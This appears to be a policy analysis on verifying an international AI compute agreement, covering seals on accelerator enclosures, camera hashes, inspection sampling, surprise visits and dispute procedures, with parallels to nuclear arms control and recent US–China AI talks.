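Once the accelerators are inside, each side applies a seal from its own stock, so neither can open the enclosure alone without leaving a trace. Each side photographs both seals and keeps a complete set of pictures, and the two sides exchange hashes of their sets so that neither can replace a photograph later.

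The IAEA goes further and shares some seals and cameras with two regional inspectorates, Euratom and ABACC. Euratom inspects civil nuclear material in the European Union. Argentina and Brazil founded ABACC in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes, and its inspectors from each country visit sites in the other. Sharing equipment avoids duplicate work, and each organisation still draws its own conclusions. But Argentina and Brazil had already decided to end their rivalry. Two governments that still expect each other to cheat should keep separate seals, which cost little more.

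Transport is the best opportunity for diversion. Scher and Thiergart recommend establishing where every chip is at one moment, then keeping it under observation. Inspectors would sign each enclosure out of the factory and into the data centre, and both sides would keep the two entries. An enclosure that didn't arrive by an agreed date would trigger an investigation.

At the data centre, inspectors compare the seals with the photographs, watch the installation and record the cabling. Cankaya expects the parties to monitor some things continuously, including the cables of the verifier's devices, everyone who enters the building, and the equipment they touch. Inspectors would check other things by random sample, such as the seals and the origin of the monitoring devices. The owner might insist that inspection teams mix people of different backgrounds who watch one another, in case the verifier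 has recruited one of them as a spy.

The owner won't want camera recordings of its data centre to leave the country, but Iran showed the risk of leaving recordings with the host. In February 2021 it began withholding the IAEA's camera recordings and said it would release them only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. The agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. For AI data centres, each camera could send both sides a daily hash of its recording. The owner could then keep the recordings but couldn't alter them without being detected, and the agreement could treat a refusal to show them as a failed challenge.

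The gateway's hashes need similar protection, since the prover might delete some before they reach the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the tap regularly sign a single fingerprint that depends on every earlier hash. If one hash were missing, the fingerprint would no longer match.

Most openings will be for repairs. If opening and resealing a server took half an hour, the cluster's 14 or so failures a day would occupy two inspectors, one from each side, for about seven hours. They would record the serial numbers of the old and new parts, apply new seals and keep the old ones. IAEA inspectors long did something similar with metal seals. They took the used seals back to Vienna, where staff compared the marks inside each one with pictures taken before its use.

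It would be quicker to replace the whole server with a sealed spare and repair the faulty one later in a guarded room. The spares would need the same seals and records as the working machines, because someone could otherwise plug them in and run them as a small hidden cluster.

When a server is retired, both sides either watch a contractor shred its accelerators or sign them over to another registered site. They also erase the enclosure's keys. The records should last as long as the verifier can challenge the work the server did, which may be for years after the server is gone.

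### How many seals to check

Suppose the owner has tampered with 1% of the cluster's 12,500 server enclosures, or 125. By the same sampling formula as for false records, about 300 random inspections a year give a 95% chance of including at least one tampered enclosure. If inspectors notice only half of the broken seals, they need about 600 inspections a year for the same chance of detecting one.

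The calculation changes if the owner cheats on a smaller scale. The table assumes 300 inspections a year and the same speed per accelerator as before.

| Enclosures tampered with | Accelerators freed | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Chance of discovery in a year, perfect inspector | Chance if the inspector notices half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (1%) | 1,000 | 12 days | 95% | 78% |
| 25 (0.2%) | 200 | 58 days | 45% | 26% |
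| 5 (0.04%) | 40 | 290 days | 11% | 6% |

Checking seals is a weak defence against a patient cheat if the treaty limit is as low as 10²⁴ operations, because five opened servers would reach it within a year and would probably escape notice. Cameras and the gateway would have to make up for this.

Inspections spread over a year would probably not find even the larger violation in time. At 300 inspections a year, inspectors would examine only about ten enclosures in the twelve days that 1,000 accelerators need to finish the job, which gives a 10% chance of finding a broken seal. A 95% chance would take 25 inspections a day, or about 9,000 a year.

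The IAEA sets a detection goal for each kind of nuclear material according to how quickly a state could make a weapon from it. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium. An AI agreement could similarly base its inspection schedule on how quickly hidden chips could reach a computing limit. Reaching a limit of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 hidden accelerators more than three years, so 300 inspections a year would be ample. With a limit of 10²⁴, the parties would need either daily inspections or a way to interrupt the work, such as memory wipes.

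### Scheduled and unannounced visits

If the owner knows which 300 enclosures the inspectors will examine, it can tamper with the others without risk of detection. Inspectors should therefore choose the enclosures at random after they arrive. Keeping the inspection date secret matters less for seals, because a broken seal will still be broken when inspectors check it.

Surprise inspections matter more for violations the owner can undo, such as connecting an extra cable or running a forbidden job. An owner who knows the dates of four visits a year can fit a twelve-day job between them. If the dates were random, at least one would fall during the job about 13% of the time. The verifier would need about 90 random visits a year for a 95% chance, and even then the inspectors would have to recognise the job when they saw it. Keeping inspectors on site is simpler than visiting that often.

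Owners can fairly object to surprise visits, because a rival could time them to coincide with secret work. Treaties have usually compromised by allowing inspections at short notice.

| Arrangement | What inspectors can do | Notice or delay | Who handles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Look for undeclared nuclear activity | 24 hours, or 2 hours if they are already on the site | The IAEA's Board of Governors |
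| New START, 2011–2026 | Make up to 18 inspections a year in the other country | At least 32 hours before they arrive | A joint commission, which needed both sides' agreement |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Request access to suspicious sites that Iran had not declared | Up to 24 days | A joint commission, by five votes out of eight |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspect any site in a member state at another member's request | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours from arrival to access | The Executive Council, which can stop an inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote |

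The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection right on paper, the challenge inspection, but no government has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. A request amounts to a public accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Under New START's yearly quota, the United States and Russia could inspect each other without making an accusation, and they carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. An AI agreement should rely mainly on a quota too. If 18 visits a year had to cover 300 enclosures, inspectors would check about 17 on each visit.

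The convention's procedure for protecting secrets, called managed access, is worth copying. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and ask inspectors to pick a limited number of rooms at random. A data centre's owner could black out screens and hide the labels on cables unrelated to the inspection.

The Iran deal's 24-day limit for resolving access disputes would be far too long for some AI violations. Its defenders argued that traces of uranium would still be there when inspectors arrived. But an owner can erase a server's memory in minutes, and in 24 days 1,000 accelerators would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. A broken seal or a recorded hash would still be there after 24 days, which is a strong argument for collecting evidence continuously.

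### Fault or cheating

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A seal that a technician scraped with a trolley may look much the same as one the owner broke on purpose.

This weakens deterrence because a cheat who can plausibly blame a malfunction may escape the penalty even after discovery. If *a* is the chance that other governments accept that the violation was deliberate, the earlier condition for deterrence, ε × *c* > *g*, becomes:

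ε × *a* × *c* > *g*.

If inspectors catch 95% of cheating and everyone believes them, the penalty has to be 1.05 times the gain to deter cheating. If others believe them only one time in five, the penalty has to be 5.3 times the gain, even with the same detection rate.

Accidental damage makes it harder to tell whether a damaged seal is evidence of tampering. If careless technicians damage 1% of a data centre's seals each year, a sample of 300 would contain about three damaged seals, or about six if the owner had also tampered with 1% of the enclosures. Finding six is roughly three times as likely with tampering as without it. An inspector who initially put the probability of cheating at 5% should then raise it only to about 14%, which is hardly enough to accuse a government.

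Larger samples make it easier to distinguish tampering from accidents. Among 3,000 enclosures, inspectors would expect about 30 damaged seals from accidents alone and 60 if tampering doubled the rate, a difference that chance could not easily explain. But a bad batch of seals could have the same effect. The parties would need to know the normal accident rate to interpret either number.

The opposite mistake is to treat every fault as a violation. Cankaya expects an agreement run this way to collapse quickly, and cites the confident but wrong assessment of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

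The parties could reduce the problem by attaching mild consequences to the number of unexplained events, whatever their cause. For seals, they could agree on a budget like the one for faults in the audit room. If more than 1.5% of seals broke in a year, the number of inspections would double automatically, without anyone having to prove intent. A hostile inspector could break seals to use up the owner's budget, so the cameras would have to record the inspectors as well. Serious penalties would still require a finding about who was responsible.

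### Settling a dispute

War on the Rocks describes a jointly run technical secretariat that would compare records of chip use with inventories and request managed access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Cankaya does not specify the stages of an investigation, but one into a broken seal or a mismatched hash might run as follows.

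1. **Preserve the evidence, within an hour.** The server stays where it is, suspended but powered, because switching it off would erase its memory. Both sides photograph the seal, put a temporary seal over it and exchange hashes of the relevant logs and recordings.
2. **Examine it together, within a day.** For a seal, specialists from both sides compare it with the original photograph and look for tool marks. For a hash, they first rule out simple faults by reading the stored data again and repeating the calculation on other machines.
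3. **Disclose more in stages, within three days.** The owner begins with the maintenance log for that server. If this doesn't explain the event, it shows the camera recordings for that aisle, then lets the audit room examine the data behind the hash, and finally allows a laboratory to dismantle the server.
4. **Stop the clock.** An owner who hasn't produced the required evidence after three days has failed the check. Otherwise delay would be the best strategy for a guilty owner.
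5. **Ask a third party to rule, within two weeks.** A panel classifies the event as an explained fault, an unexplained fault or a deliberate violation, and publishes its reasons without the owner's secrets.

The time limits are illustrative, but the order of the steps matters because the early ones let an honest owner clear up most events while revealing little. Only the rare unresolved case goes to a laboratory. Cankaya wants the optical parts in his system to be easy to replace while it is running, so that inspectors can immediately take a suspicious one to a laboratory. Sealed spare servers would allow the same.

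A hash dispute is in one respect easier to settle than a seal dispute, because a prover that can't produce data matching the hash fails outright, whatever its motive. The prover would blame a faulty disk, so the agreement should require it to keep several copies of the data. A broken seal allows no such test, since the owner can't prove that nobody went through the gap.

Whether the last step works depends on the choice of panel. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission could do nothing unless both the United States and Russia took part. Russia refused to resume inspections in August 2022, postponed a meeting of the commission that November and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Iran deal avoided this problem by letting five of the eight members of its commission decide on access, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block an inspection. However,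 no voting rule could prevent a country from leaving the deal, as the United States did in 2018.

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements also set a rule for disputes about what the agreement means. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a side names nobody within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint someone, so a boycott doesn't stop the case. An AI agreement could use the same rule with a much shorter deadline. The rivals would still have to accept the person chosen, and it would again be difficult to find a third party that neither can pressure.

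### Three inspections or seven

The number of inspections is ultimately a political decision. In talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union saw them as an opportunity for spying.

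Neither offer, three inspections or seven, came from a technical calculation. If a year had produced 50 suspicious tremors, one of them a secret test, three inspections chosen at random would have found it 6% of the time and seven would have found it 14% of the time. Inspectors could have improved these odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but detection would still have been far from certain. The governments disagreed about how much exposure to inspection to accept in return for less doubt about secret tests. They never settled on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

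Negotiators on AI would face the same choice. The formula gives the chance of discovery for any number of inspections, but they would have to decide whether a 95% chance is enough and whether it is worth showing a rival 300 enclosures. Better analysis may not bring the two sides closer. An article in War on the Rocks argues that software that helps inspectors spot violations also lets them infer more secrets from the same visit, so the owner may offer less access as inspectors improve. The article recommends that the owner be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but describes any guarantee of this against a state as unproven.

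### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but have not publicly discussed how to check each other. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system in September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The first exchange took place within trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The American text gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government's wording on the dialogue mentions inspections or compliance.

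The agenda had grown a little by November. Bessent expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding.

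Governance modules could do little to verify compliance with that understanding, even if it were written down. A gateway can record what a model produced, but it cannot record whether an officer considered the answer before giving an order.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected only a notification system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff for this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

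If the two governments wanted to go further, they could start by having inspectors count chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think this work could begin immediately, while most other methods need years of research. Using the incident channel would also be good practice for handling a broken seal, since both require officials who can reach each other quickly and have already agreed which events matter.
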